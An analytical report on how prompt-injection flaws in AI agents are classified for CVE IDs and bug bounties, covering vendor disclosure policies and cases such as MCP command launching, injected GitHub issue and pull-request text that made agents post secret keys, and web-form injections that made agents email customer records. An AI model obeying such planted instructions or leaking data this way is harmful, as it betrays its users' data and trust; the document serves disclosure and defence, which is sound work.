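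A builder who argues that nobody can use a language model securely is therefore arguing for one shared ID rather than a separate ID for its own product. The builder has to persuade the CNA, because a CNA that is unsure assigns separate IDs to the implementations. The record then goes on the products people install rather than on the model or protocol beneath them, and the rule does not require anyone to redesign anything.

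### What the AI working group has concluded

The CVE Program's rules for recognising vulnerabilities and assigning IDs do not mention prompt injection. A working group on AI, which began in August 2024 according to Keller, has been trying to provide guidance. Early on, it asked its members which cases should get a CVE ID, and the answers were "surprisingly mixed", according to minutes from January 2025 (CVE Program, 2025). The members had volunteered to work on the question, so their disagreement probably reflects uncertainty in the rules more than unfamiliarity with them.

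By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. It covered prompt injection, among other issues, and aimed to clarify when a flaw in an AI system should get a CVE ID. The group told the CVE Board that the trouble usually lies in how products apply a model, and less often in the model itself. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* similarly argues that weaknesses such as a model's response to adversarial prompts look like vulnerabilities but do not fit the CVE definition. NVIDIA makes AI models and hardware, so it has an interest in what gets an ID, but the position is consistent with the technical evidence that a product's safety depends on what surrounds the model.

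Keller reports the group's early conclusion that a prompt injection generally should not receive an ID if it merely gets past a detector, but can receive one if it produces a classic security weakness, such as the exposure of personal data. The mail assistant's leak seems to be the second kind, although Keller's account is second-hand and covers only the group's early thinking.

The program's 2026 forum on AI, held on 30 July, added little on this question. It was about the many vulnerabilities that AI tools now discover in ordinary software. The notes from the CVE Program (2026) list "Prompt attacks" among the new risks that some participants mentioned. Participants also complained of reports that ignore a product's trust model, meaning its assumptions about who may do what, and of conflicts between CNAs over scope. Both complaints could easily arise over the mail assistant.

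The CVE Program offers a more useful hint in a pilot that lets leading AI companies act as CNAs for flaws they discover. *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* suggests having a model consider whether the underlying problem is that a function should not have been exposed in the default configuration. It also tells these companies not to assign an ID if untrusted input could reach the flaw only in an unsupported or unrealistic installation. That rule clearly would not exclude the mail assistant's flaw, since receiving mail from strangers is ordinary use.

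### Two readings of the mail assistant

Suppose two experienced CNAs receive the same report. The assistant sends mail without confirmation by default. The vendor's manual explains that the assistant can act on requests in messages and warns users to check its work. The vendor also filters for injected instructions, but the stranger's message got past the filter.

One CNA assigns an ID because it thinks people who connect an assistant to their files still expect strangers to be unable to read them, and the leak violates that implicit policy. The default allows direct exploitation. The flaw is that nothing besides the bypassed filter checked whether the contract could go to that recipient. Deployers also need to reassess which files they connect. The ID applies to this assistant, not to language models in general, because a confirmation step would have prevented the leak. The CNA might cite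 both CWE-441 and CWE-1427, since a record can list more than one weakness.

The other CNA declines. The user told the assistant to deal with whatever it could, which included replying to requests, and the assistant used only permissions the user had given it. The manual describes the behaviour, and the risk of prompt injection is widely known, so the CNA may treat the default as acceptable. The only failure was in a filter that everyone knew was imperfect.

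The CNAs agree on every technical fact but disagree about what the user authorised by giving a broad instruction, and whether the vendor is still responsible for a documented danger. The case for assigning an ID is stronger, because an instruction to deal with the mail is weak evidence that the user meant to let strangers choose which contracts they receive. A CNA that is still undecided should assign one. But a CNA that declines is not clearly misreading the rules, particularly if the warning was prominent and the user could easily have required confirmation.

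If the vendor is the CNA and declines to assign an ID, its interpretation stands until a dispute or publication brings in someone else. If another CNA then assigns one, the vendor can contest it, and the public record may carry a "disputed" tag with an explanation. Some records stay disputed permanently. When the CVE Board discussed these records in October 2025, some participants wanted a panel to make final decisions, while others preferred to show both positions and let the organisations that run the product judge.

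## What vendors say they will accept

Most people who find a flaw start with the vendor's disclosure policy, the published rules on which security reports the vendor accepts, rewards and makes public. A finder has to rely on it to judge whether the vendor would welcome a report about the mail assistant, where to send it and whether it could earn money.

### A survey of 264 vendors

Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They took the companies from nine lists of AI products published by Gartner, a market research firm. To find each company's policy, they checked bug bounty platforms (sites that handle reports and payments for many vendors) and the files where websites list their security contacts, and ran web searches.

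The study found documents for 168 of the 264 companies. The other 96, or 36%, had no reporting channel, not even an email address. About 40% of the 264 ran a bug bounty programme, which pays for valid reports, and 16% accepted reports without paying. The remaining companies with a channel gave only a contact address.

Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and labelled each by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher labelled the rest. The team also used archived pages to trace 205 changes to AI-related rules between 2018 and August 2025.

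The next table shows how often the policies listed each type of flaw as in or out of scope. In model extraction, an attacker copies a vendor's model or its secrets. In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to ignore its own safety rules.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined by a security goal, such as data access or authorisation | 29 | 3 | 91% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
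| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Only fourteen policies mentioned prompt injection, so a few different decisions would change the percentages considerably. If two of the ten policies that accepted it had excluded it, the acceptance rate would be 57%, and if two of the four that excluded it had accepted it, the rate would be 86%. At least 250 of the 264 vendors had no stated position on prompt injection.

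The gap between the first row and the others is more useful, because a finder's description can determine which row a flaw falls in. The mail assistant's leak belongs in the first row if the finder calls it unauthorised access to a user's files, and in the third if the finder calls it a prompt injection. Piao and colleagues observe that vendors more readily accept an AI flaw described by the security property it violates than one described by the name of a technique. This isn't a controlled comparison, since different vendors chose different descriptions. Still, it probably helps to name the stolen contract in the report's title and explain the injection in the details.

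Seven vendors excluded some reports because the "attack" was expected model behaviour, in effect answering "Working as Intended" in advance. Skyscanner, the travel site, called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two said they could not patch the problem. The study doesn't match these reasons to types of flaw, so some of the exclusions probably concern chatbots that say something false or rude, rather than agents that take actions such as mailing out a contract.

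### Why "restrictive" mostly means absent

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles.

The proactive group has 46 members (17%). Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage AI reports and explain in some detail what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their ordinary lists with little explanation. The remaining eight, which at the time included OpenAI and GitHub, kept AI issues out of their reward programmes but offered an unpaid channel for reporting them.

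The silent group is the largest, with 115 vendors (44%) that accept security reports but have no AI rules of their own. A vendor without AI rules may still fix AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had none in its policy but had patched a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. For 49 of these vendors, the outside platform that hosts the policy has added AI categories to its reporting form, but a finder still can't tell whether the vendor will accept reports in those categories.

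The restrictive group has 103 vendors (39%), but 96 of those are the companies with no channel for any kind of report. Only seven, less than 3% of the sample, explicitly refused AI reports, and one of them, the bank Nubank, called its exclusion temporary. The survey therefore offers little evidence that AI companies commonly have written policies refusing these reports, and far more of them have written nothing about the subject.

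The study has some inconsistencies. It counts 46 proactive vendors and seven that refuse, which makes 53, but only 48 policies that mention AI. It dates Asana's acceptance of prompt injection to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another, and both dates are hard to believe if, as David C writes, the term dates from 2022. These problems don't affect the main findings much, but I would not rely on the earliest part of the timeline.

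### What Google's sentence was about

One of two views that Piao and colleagues consider is that existing policies already cover AI flaws. On this view, if a product leaks customer data, the vendor should fix it whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. They think most vendors hold this view, because 82% have no AI-specific rules. That inference is weak, since the 82% includes every company with no policy at all.

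The other view is that AI flaws need their own rules, because a vendor may have to retrain a model instead of patching a line of code. The authors quote OpenAI as explaining that model security issues are not standalone vulnerabilities it can fix directly, and Google as stating that abuse risks are often inherent to product features. They take such statements to suggest that vendors are "shipping products that they acknowledge can never be fixed", at least not directly, and they expect customers to end up buying add-on filters.

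Google's sentence, from its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, doesn't support this reading. It concerns product features in general, though the study at one point inserts "[AI]" into the quotation. Google adds that it often shouldn't disable such features, but that they "require protections mitigating their exploitation at scale". The programme pays people who find features without enough protection.

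One of Google's examples closely resembles the coupon. A social network lets users import their contacts to see which friends have joined. That is a feature, but without a limit on lookups, a spammer can use it to build a huge database of users. Google accepts such a report if it reveals "a design or implementation issue" that could lead to significant harm. In March 2025, the maximum reward was $13,337, for an attack with high impact and high probability.

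The programme is also older than the current generation of AI products. Brown and Henson (2018), of Google's trust and safety team, formally invited reports of abuse methods that were "not strictly security vulnerabilities". Google had already been rewarding some of these reports informally for two years. In an annual review, Google (2025) counted over 250 valid abuse reports and more than $290,000 in rewards, or roughly $1,200 a report. A vendor can therefore regard a risk as inherent in a feature and still accept the job of limiting it.

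### Google after the survey

Google published criteria for AI reports (Google, 2023) and later included them in its abuse programme's rules. By March 2025, Google accepted reports under those rules of prompt injections that victims could not see and that changed their accounts or assets. It excluded jailbreaks, which affect only the user's own session.

Google moved these issues to a separate AI programme in October 2025, a month after the survey appeared. Press coverage of the programme's scope can seem contradictory. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but attacks that leak sensitive information without the user's approval as in scope. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives a qualifying example of a prompt injection that summarises all of someone's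 email and sends the summary to the attacker.

Google probably pays for an injection only if it causes one of the listed harms, and not if it only changes what the model says. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) directs concerns about content to each product's feedback button, which records details that Google's safety teams need for retraining.

One Google panel now judges AI reports against both the abuse and the security reward tables and pays the higher amount, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. This less noticed change matters more for feature abuse, because a finder can now be paid without first settling whether the mail assistant's behaviour is a vulnerability or a misused feature. heise online's *Google* reported that Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, $390,000 of it through the new programme.

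Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, reported that Google has since stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source programme, because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed reviewers. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, describes the stop as temporary. The freeze does not close Google's separate AI programme, but it gives other vendors a reason to demand stronger proof before they read a report.

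### OpenAI's reversal

OpenAI has expanded what it accepts the most since the survey. In March 2026, it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for misuse and harmful behaviour, including cases that would not count as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The first risk on its list is text from a third party that hijacks a user's agent and makes it take a harmful action or leak sensitive information. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* describes the programme as covering both design and implementation issues. General jailbreaks remain out of scope, although OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes for particular kinds.

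To qualify, the hijack must work at least 50% of the time. A threshold saves analysts from investigating behaviour they can't reproduce, but this one also excludes attacks that would worry a customer. If an email hijacks the agent in 10% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends seven has a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9⁷), and the emails cost almost nothing to send.

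For harms outside its listed categories, OpenAI may pay if the finder shows a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second requirement would be easier to meet for a finder who reports a missing check than for one who thinks the agent has the wrong combination of tools.

### GitHub and Microsoft

According to Piao and colleagues, Microsoft revised its AI rules more often than any other vendor in the survey, mainly to refine its rewards, and it publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, has unusually explicit rules about features that work as designed. These rules cover GitHub's Copilot products, including an agent that can write code and propose changes, but reports about the Copilot chat extension for Microsoft's code editor go to Microsoft.

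GitHub says it already knows that text in files, comments and descriptions can steer Copilot, and it does not reward reports that show only this. A prompt injection may qualify if it has a concrete security impact, such as exposing data from another repository (a project's store of code) or causing actions "without required user confirmation". This is more generous than the position quoted in the survey, where GitHub accepted a low risk for the sake of usability.

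GitHub's rules are stricter about reports on the agent's ordinary work. Anyone with permission to assign tasks in a repository can direct the agent, and a task's text can influence what it does there. GitHub says this is intended. It says reports that the agent read the repository's code or ran its setup steps "describe the feature working". If a user approves a harmful change prompted by an attacker's text, GitHub attributes the outcome to the user's decision.

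GitHub applies similar reasoning to its MCP server, the connector that gives outside agents access to GitHub. The server uses the customer's credentials, so a qualifying report must show it returning data or taking an action that those credentials don't allow. Read literally, this rule excludes a confused deputy attack like the one Willison described, in which the agent is allowed to read the private code and the attacker gets it to publish what it finds. The broader rule on exposure between repositories might still cover such an attack.

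### What Anthropic leaves unsaid

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) covers technical flaws such as SQL injection and excludes "content issues with model prompts and responses". In May 2026, Anthropic closed its unpaid reporting programme on the HackerOne platform and directed people reporting flaws to a paid public programme, according to the closed programme's notice (Anthropic, 2026).

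The paid programme's rules cover vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code, and exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. They do not mention prompt injection. An injected email that makes an agent send a file could be in or out of scope, because the model's response causes the action and the product's code carries it out. A separate Anthropic bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, but it concerned dangerous information about weapons and did not cover hijacked agents.

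Anthropic directly addresses one feature, a mode in which its coding agent, Claude Code, edits files without asking each time. Other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic calls this "the responsibility of the user that enables auto-accept-edits mode" and does not consider it a vulnerability. This position resembles the CVE rule on documented changes to a default setting. It is reasonable if users understand that permission to edit files can become permission to run code, but many may not.

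Under the same rules, Anthropic may pay a $100 bounty for a report that leads it to document a risk. The product then gets a warning, but its design doesn't change.

### The mail assistant under four sets of rules

Suppose each of these vendors had made the mail assistant and applied its current rules to the report. The assistant sends mail without asking, and the stranger has obtained the contract by sending the assistant a message.

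| Rules | Best ground for accepting the report | Best ground for refusing it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI programme, as SecurityWeek describes it | The assistant leaked sensitive data without the user's approval | The user's broad instruction counted as approval |
| OpenAI | A third party's text hijacked the agent and obtained private data | The attack works less than half the time |
| GitHub | The attack had a concrete impact, the loss of a private file | The user's account could already open the file, and no confirmation was required |
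| Anthropic | The product's code let a stranger obtain a user's file | The problem lies in the model's response |

Google and OpenAI would probably accept the report. Under GitHub's rules, the outcome depends on the word "required". The report would clearly qualify if the attacker got around an existing confirmation step. But if the designers never included one, there is nothing to bypass, so the less cautious design is harder to report. In its record for Vibe-Trading, VulnCheck instead counted the missing approval step as part of the flaw.

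### From written rules to actual decisions

A policy survey can't show how analysts apply these words to a real report. Google leaves the final reward amount to its panel's discretion, and Anthropic decides "at our sole discretion" whether a vulnerability exists. Ten of the surveyed vendors ran private programmes whose rules only invited researchers could see.

A vendor that pays a bug bounty also won't necessarily warn the public. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* is about three companies, all in the survey's most supportive group.

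Anthropic says it is working on a broader fix for flaws that bypass Claude Code's permission prompt, and that it will probably close new reports as duplicates if that work will fix the flaws they describe. Someone who counted only accepted and rejected reports would record those closures as refusals, even though Anthropic was changing the design.

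## What happened when researchers reported such flaws

### A launcher that runs any command

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Some servers run elsewhere, and the agent's software contacts them over a network. Others run on the same machine, and the agent's software has to start them. Developers call this local method stdio because messages travel through the standard input and output channels. Obsidian Security's *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* describes how a configuration names a command and its settings, and the software runs that command. Many tools need to work this way because they use files, code or a browser on the user's machine. Local programs also don't need an open network port.

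Researchers at OX Security, another security company, came across stdio while examining GPT Researcher, an agent that lets people configure their own MCP server. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*, any command they entered ran on the host machine, even if no working MCP server started and the page returned an error. They first suspected a LangChain adapter, then traced the behaviour to the official MCP software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code that developers build on.

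OX published its findings in April 2026, in OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*. It had found several ways for an outsider to choose the command:

- Some products had a settings page that anyone could reach.
- Some had removed the local option from the page, but the software behind it still accepted a request for it.
- Some filtered commands, and the researchers got around the filter.
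- In Windsurf, a coding tool, text on a web page could make the agent rewrite its own configuration.

OX counted more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. These figures measure possible exposure, and a download is weak evidence that a stranger can reach the configuration. The stronger evidence is that OX ran commands on six live commercial platforms.

Anthropic, which created MCP, declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that this word is all Anthropic said on the record. According to OX, Anthropic's fuller position is that the launch method is a secure default and developers must sanitise their inputs.

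In a longer statement to OX, quoted by ITPro, Anthropic said, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability". Its reason was that the user has to approve the change to the configuration file. That makes sense for a coding agent on someone's own computer, but it doesn't cover a visitor who enters a command on somebody else's server, where nobody approves anything. Anthropic may have been replying to only one part of the report.

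After OX's first report, Anthropic changed its security policy. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* quotes the new advice that developers should use MCP adapters, especially stdio ones, "with caution".

Makers of the affected products responded in different ways, and many of the flaws got CVE IDs. OX Security's April table has ten rows but only nine different IDs, because it lists Bisheng's ID, CVE-2026-33224, for Jaaz as well. Jaaz's ID is CVE-2026-30616, according to OX's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. OX's count of ten was therefore right. The advisory now lists twelve IDs, including ones for the agent builders Flowise and LangBot.

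Assigning an ID to a flaw did not guarantee that it would be fixed. In the April table, OX marked three of the ten products as patched, one as having added a warning, and six only as reported. Obsidian writes that Windsurf, one of those six, has fixed its flaw, but OX's advisory still lists all versions of Windsurf as affected.

### Whether the protocol could have prevented it

The case for Anthropic's answer is that a launcher must be able to start programs. For an agent to work with a user's local files, some program must start on that user's machine, and the configuration has to name it. According to VentureBeat, the best technical argument for Anthropic's position is that sanitising the command would either break the method or move the harmful part one layer down.

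Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, attributes the fault to products that let untrusted input reach the configuration. He calls OX's phrase about the "core" of MCP "a little generous". He helps make an MCP server, so he has some interest in the protocol's reputation, but his technical description matches OX's own examples.

OX replies that developers are not security engineers, and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the same danger in an official SDK they trust. It proposed that the SDKs either accept only commands from an approved list or use "manifest-only execution", which presumably means starting only programs declared in advance. One change to the SDKs would then protect every product built on them.

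Flowise already allowed only five commands, all common developer tools. But several of those tools exist to download and run other code, so an attacker could use a permitted command to start a forbidden program. OX and Obsidian each found a way to do this, and their reports share one CVE ID. Flowise then blocked the risky options, which also disrupted some legitimate uses. Obsidian found another setting with the same effect as a blocked option. It didn't report this setting privately because it expected an "endless cleanup cycle".

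OX's own findings count against a simple list of approved commands, because OX had bypassed similar lists in Flowise and Upsonic. A manifest might work better if it fixed the exact program and its settings, but somebody would have to decide what goes into it, and an agent that can edit the configuration might be able to edit the manifest too.

Obsidian recommended running each local program in isolation or turning the feature off by default. Flowise preferred to block known dangers without "completely disabling features that users may rely on". The feature is off in Flowise's own cloud service but on by default for people who install Flowise on their own servers. An attacker can target them by sharing a workflow online, because importing the workflow starts the command.

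LiteLLM, a product that connects applications to language models, kept the ability to launch commands locally but restricted it to administrators. If only trusted people can choose the command, launching it is no more dangerous than installing software, so developers can use the specification securely. Under CVE rule 4.2.14, each product that used it insecurely should therefore get its own CVE ID, which is roughly what happened.

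Anthropic's answer therefore justifies the classification fairly well, but it is weaker as a defence of the design. The rule depends on whether developers *can* use a specification safely, not on how many do. It therefore gives no weight to OX's best evidence, which is that so many separate teams made the same mistake. Obsidian rejects the idea that stdio is inherently a vulnerability, but still thinks developers should keep such features off by default where possible and document the danger.

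### The July specification and a later case

MCP's next specification came out on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) describes it as the largest revision since launch. The main changes make remote servers easier to run, tighten authorisation and set rules for retiring old features. None of them addresses which commands a local configuration may specify.

Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, a guide to the release candidate, lists stdio among the remaining connection methods. In the final changelog, Model Context Protocol (2026) still advises stdio programs on how to log their activity. The project also leaves isolation to whoever runs the programs. In its SDK security policy, it says that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run", and that the SDK's stdio method is not a sandbox (a closed-off space for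 running untrusted code).

The Model Context Protocol project has acknowledged a closely related danger, which is that during one-click installation a product may run a command the user never sees. Its proposal, *MCP client security requirements for local server*, concerns the products that start servers, so it divides responsibility in the same way as Anthropic's answer.

By the time OX published, Anthropic may not have been able to rewrite the MCP standard alone. It had given MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation four months earlier, in December 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol has critical security flaw exposed*.

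In a case from August, any logged-in user of LangBot, which connects language models to messaging services, could add or change a local MCP server and so run commands on the host. The flaw received an ID, CVE-2026-54449, and a severity of 8.8 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-54449* (2026) attributes it to the lack of "an adequate authorization boundary". On this description, the fault is that LangBot let the wrong people choose the command. That is close to Obsidian's test, which is whether someone less trusted can decide what a more trusted system launches without authorisation, isolation or explicit approval.

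### Three agents that read GitHub

Many GitHub projects run automated jobs whenever someone proposes a code change (a pull request) or reports a problem (an issue). AI vendors now offer agents that do some of this work. These agents read text written by outsiders, and the environment they run in may also hold secret keys to the project's accounts.

Aonan Guan, a security researcher, got three of these agents to reveal such keys by writing instructions into the text they read. The agents posted the keys on GitHub, where he could read them, so he needed no outside server. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped him extend the method beyond the first product. Guan published the results on 15 April 2026 in a post that ThreatCluster reproduced as *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026).

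| Product | Where the instructions were | What the vendor changed or promised | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | The title of a pull request | Blocked one command and added security advice to the documentation | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | The title and comments of an issue | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt | $1,337 |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | A hidden comment in an issue | Said it was exploring further restrictions | $500 |

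Anthropic received its report in October 2025. According to The Next Web, it asked whether the attack could also take GitHub access tokens, and Guan confirmed that it could. Anthropic then raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid $100. In its reply, Anthropic told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

That is a weak answer for a security reviewer, whose job includes reading code from people the project may not trust. Anthropic's repair was also narrow. It blocked a command that lists running programs, but Guan says another command would reveal the same keys, though he said in an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* that he had not tried a full bypass after the repair. He would have given the agent only the few tools it needs for a review. He also told SecurityWeek that Google's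 fix left Gemini's tools unchanged, so the agent could do as much damage as before if the new instructions failed.

GitHub first closed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. Guan then took apart the product's code and found a filter that hid keys from the commands the agent ran. The filter didn't cover other programs running alongside, and the agent could read the keys from those. After Guan showed that this existing protection had failed, GitHub reopened the report, paid him, and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation".

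The attacks work only under certain conditions. By default, GitHub doesn't give secret keys to jobs started by pull requests from outside copies of a project, so some projects are exposed only because their maintainers changed that setting. In the Copilot case, someone on the project must also assign the issue to the agent, but that person sees only an innocent request because GitHub's normal page view hides the comment.

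When The Next Web reported on the cases, none of the three vendors had assigned a CVE ID or published an advisory. There is a good argument under CVE rule 4.2.2.2 that they should have, because people running the agents needed to install updates, remove unneeded tools and replace any exposed keys.

### Two web forms, two outcomes

Capsule Security, a company that studies agents, found nearly the same weakness in products from Microsoft and Salesforce. Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets organisations build their own agents. Capsule put instructions into an ordinary web form, and a Copilot Studio agent that processed the form looked up customer data and emailed it to an outside address. Salesforce's Agentforce had a similar problem with the public forms that businesses use to collect sales enquiries. The agent fetched records about other potential customers and emailed them out, and Capsule found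 no limit on how many records it would send.

Capsule reported the Copilot Studio flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026, according to Claw Times. A week later Microsoft published it as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity score of 7.5. Capsule called it "highly unusual" to assign a CVE ID to a prompt injection in a platform for building agents, though Microsoft had already assigned one to EchoLeak, an attack on its office assistant.

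The CVE record could be more informative. In the CVE Program's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft says only that an attacker without an account could obtain sensitive information. It doesn't mention a prompt or a form, and it classifies the flaw as ordinary command injection, so anyone who searches the records for MITRE's prompt injection category will miss it. Microsoft also lists the product as available only as a hosted service, so customers had no patch to install. They could still have used guidance on which agents to check for signs of a leak.

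CSO Online reported, in an article copied on longform.social, that Salesforce accepted that the injection worked but called the way data got out "configuration-specific". Customers could already require a person to approve the agent's actions. Capsule objected to this framing. After further press coverage, Salesforce said it had "remediated the specific scenario described" and now required human approval by default for agent actions involving email. At the time of disclosure, it had not assigned a CVE ID or issued a public advisory.

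So the company with no ID for its flaw announced the clearer change to its design. That change also weakens the company's first answer, because a vendor that ships a product with an existing safe setting turned off has chosen the configuration most customers will use.

In September 2025, before Capsule's attack, researchers at Noma Labs showed that Agentforce could send customer data out through an image link. Willison explains that Salesforce allowed images only from trusted addresses, but one trusted domain had expired and the researchers registered it. Salesforce corrected its list and stopped the agent from producing links to untrusted sites. These changes did not prevent Capsule's attack, which sent data out by email.

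The published evidence doesn't establish that Microsoft's patch failed, although some reports describe it as incomplete. Claw Times writes that it "did not fully prevent data exfiltration", and a copy of VentureBeat's article has the title *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway*. As evidence, Claw Times reports that Microsoft's safety system flagged Capsule's request as suspicious during testing, yet the data still left. The detector failed to stop that attack, but Claw Times cites no test showing that the attack worked after 15 January. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce patch AI agent flaws that could leak sensitive data* (2026) reports that both companies have addressed their flaws. The same attack may well be possible through some other route.

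### Bargury's case against reporting each prompt

Security researcher Michael Bargury argued in April 2025 that much of this reporting is misdirected. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, published on his site mbgsec, he reasons that nobody can fix prompt injection. If a vendor blocks one successful prompt, someone will find another, often the same day, so calling the first one "fixed" makes defenders feel safer than they are.

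In his view, an injection demonstrates a trade-off the vendor has already made: "It's not a bug, it's a design choice." An attacker who takes control of an agent can make it do anything it can do for its user, so a more powerful agent is more dangerous. He thinks customers should know how much risk they have accepted, and that a vivid demonstration helps them see it.

Bargury would treat successful prompts like malware. Any general-purpose operating system can run harmful programs. When researchers find a new one, they quickly publish a fingerprint of the file so that others can block it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft or Apple and waiting for a repair. Nobody then considers malware in general fixed. He would keep private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, which a vendor may have made without realising.

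The history of Flowise supports him. Each new filter led to a new bypass, until Obsidian stopped reporting the bypasses and argued for a different design. Agentforce is a milder example. But his premise is too strong if it means that no report of a successful prompt can lead to a lasting fix. Requiring approval before an agent sends email limits the damage whatever the prompt contains. It is also often hard to know in advance whether a prompt exposes an architectural mistake. GitHub initially dismissed Guan's report as a known issue, but he later found a filter that protected one program and left others exposed.

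A prompt that a researcher has just invented also differs from malware because attackers may not know about it yet. Criminals usually already have malware when researchers find it, so publishing its fingerprint does defenders little harm. Publishing a new prompt at once could harm users of a hosted product whom the vendor might have protected within days.

The Next Web raises the opposite concern, that without a CVE ID or an advisory, someone running an old version of one of the agents Guan tested may never learn of the danger.

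Bargury would probably agree, since he wants more openness. The objection applies better to a vendor that borrows half of his argument and publishes nothing because it considers prompt injection a known limitation. An established system distributes malware warnings to the people who need them, but according to The Next Web, nothing comparable exists for agents. Until it does, a CVE record that describes the design comes fairly close to what Bargury asks for. VulnCheck's record for Vibe-Trading, for example, describes the missing approval step rather than the wording of an attack.

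### What vendors mean by "expected behaviour"

OX has published a partial list of projects that rejected its reports, saying the behaviour was expected. The thirteen listed include products from Amazon, NVIDIA, Google and Anthropic. Some gave much better reasons than others.

One argument is that the product exists to run the user's code. This is convincing when the person giving the command owns the machine, but less so when a tool designed for private use is later put on the internet. Obsidian found that the makers of several such tools, including GPT Researcher and Jaaz, still regarded the behaviour as normal for a local tool even after their products had received CVE IDs. Obsidian partly sympathises with them, and tells people who put these tools online to add their own access controls.

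Other projects pointed to the developers who build on them. LangChain told OX that application authors must validate input from untrusted sources, and FastMCP, a toolkit for building MCP servers, said that starting a program is part of the MCP specification. Leaving validation to application authors works only if they know they are responsible for it and have a practical way to do it. LiteLLM's restriction to administrators shows that at least some of them do.

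Several projects replied that the code runs in a sandbox. OX concedes that this can protect other users' data, but notes that an attacker could still use the machine to mine cryptocurrency or disguise the source of internet traffic. These harms are much smaller than the loss of a company's keys.

Cursor answered that the user has to click "accept" before the agent can change the configuration. OX objects that people may approve the change without knowing what it contains. Obsidian replies that approval already has this effect in coding tools. Marking a project as trusted in Claude Code, for example, allows the project's files to run commands. The disagreement is partly about what the approval window shows. A user who sees the full command has authorised much more than one who sees only a request to edit a settings file. Windsurf, which asked for no approval, was the only coding tool in this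 group to receive an ID.

Google's reply about Gemini CLI, as flyingpenguin summarises it, was "Known issue, no CVE, no fix planned near-term". Google indicated its priorities without claiming that the behaviour is desirable. GitHub likewise admitted a weakness when it cited an "architectural limitation". Counting these two replies as "expected behaviour" would overstate how often vendors defend their designs.

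### The reports that never become disputes

These cases can't be used to estimate how often vendors refuse to fix a design. A finder whose report leads to a quick repair may have little to write about, while a refusal by a famous company makes news, which biases the published record towards disputes. But refusals can also be missing from the record, because a finder who receives a polite one may give up without publishing, and some reward programmes are private.

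OX comes closest to providing a total, with more than 30 disclosures about the MCP launch method. Its thirteen named refusals would be up to about 40% of these, but it says the list of refusals is incomplete. All of these reports came from one company and concerned one underlying behaviour, so they are weak evidence of how the same vendors would treat a mail assistant that forwards a contract.

Researchers who report flaws also choose which of a vendor's words to publish. Most of what is known about Anthropic's position on MCP comes from OX, which has since added detection of the problem to the products it sells. Guan quotes the vendors' replies at more length, but he is also a party to the dispute. The vendors could give their side by publishing their own reasons. When VentureBeat wrote about OX's findings, Anthropic had issued no separate public statement on them, and it did not answer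 the publication's request for comment.

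## Earlier features that were abused and then redesigned

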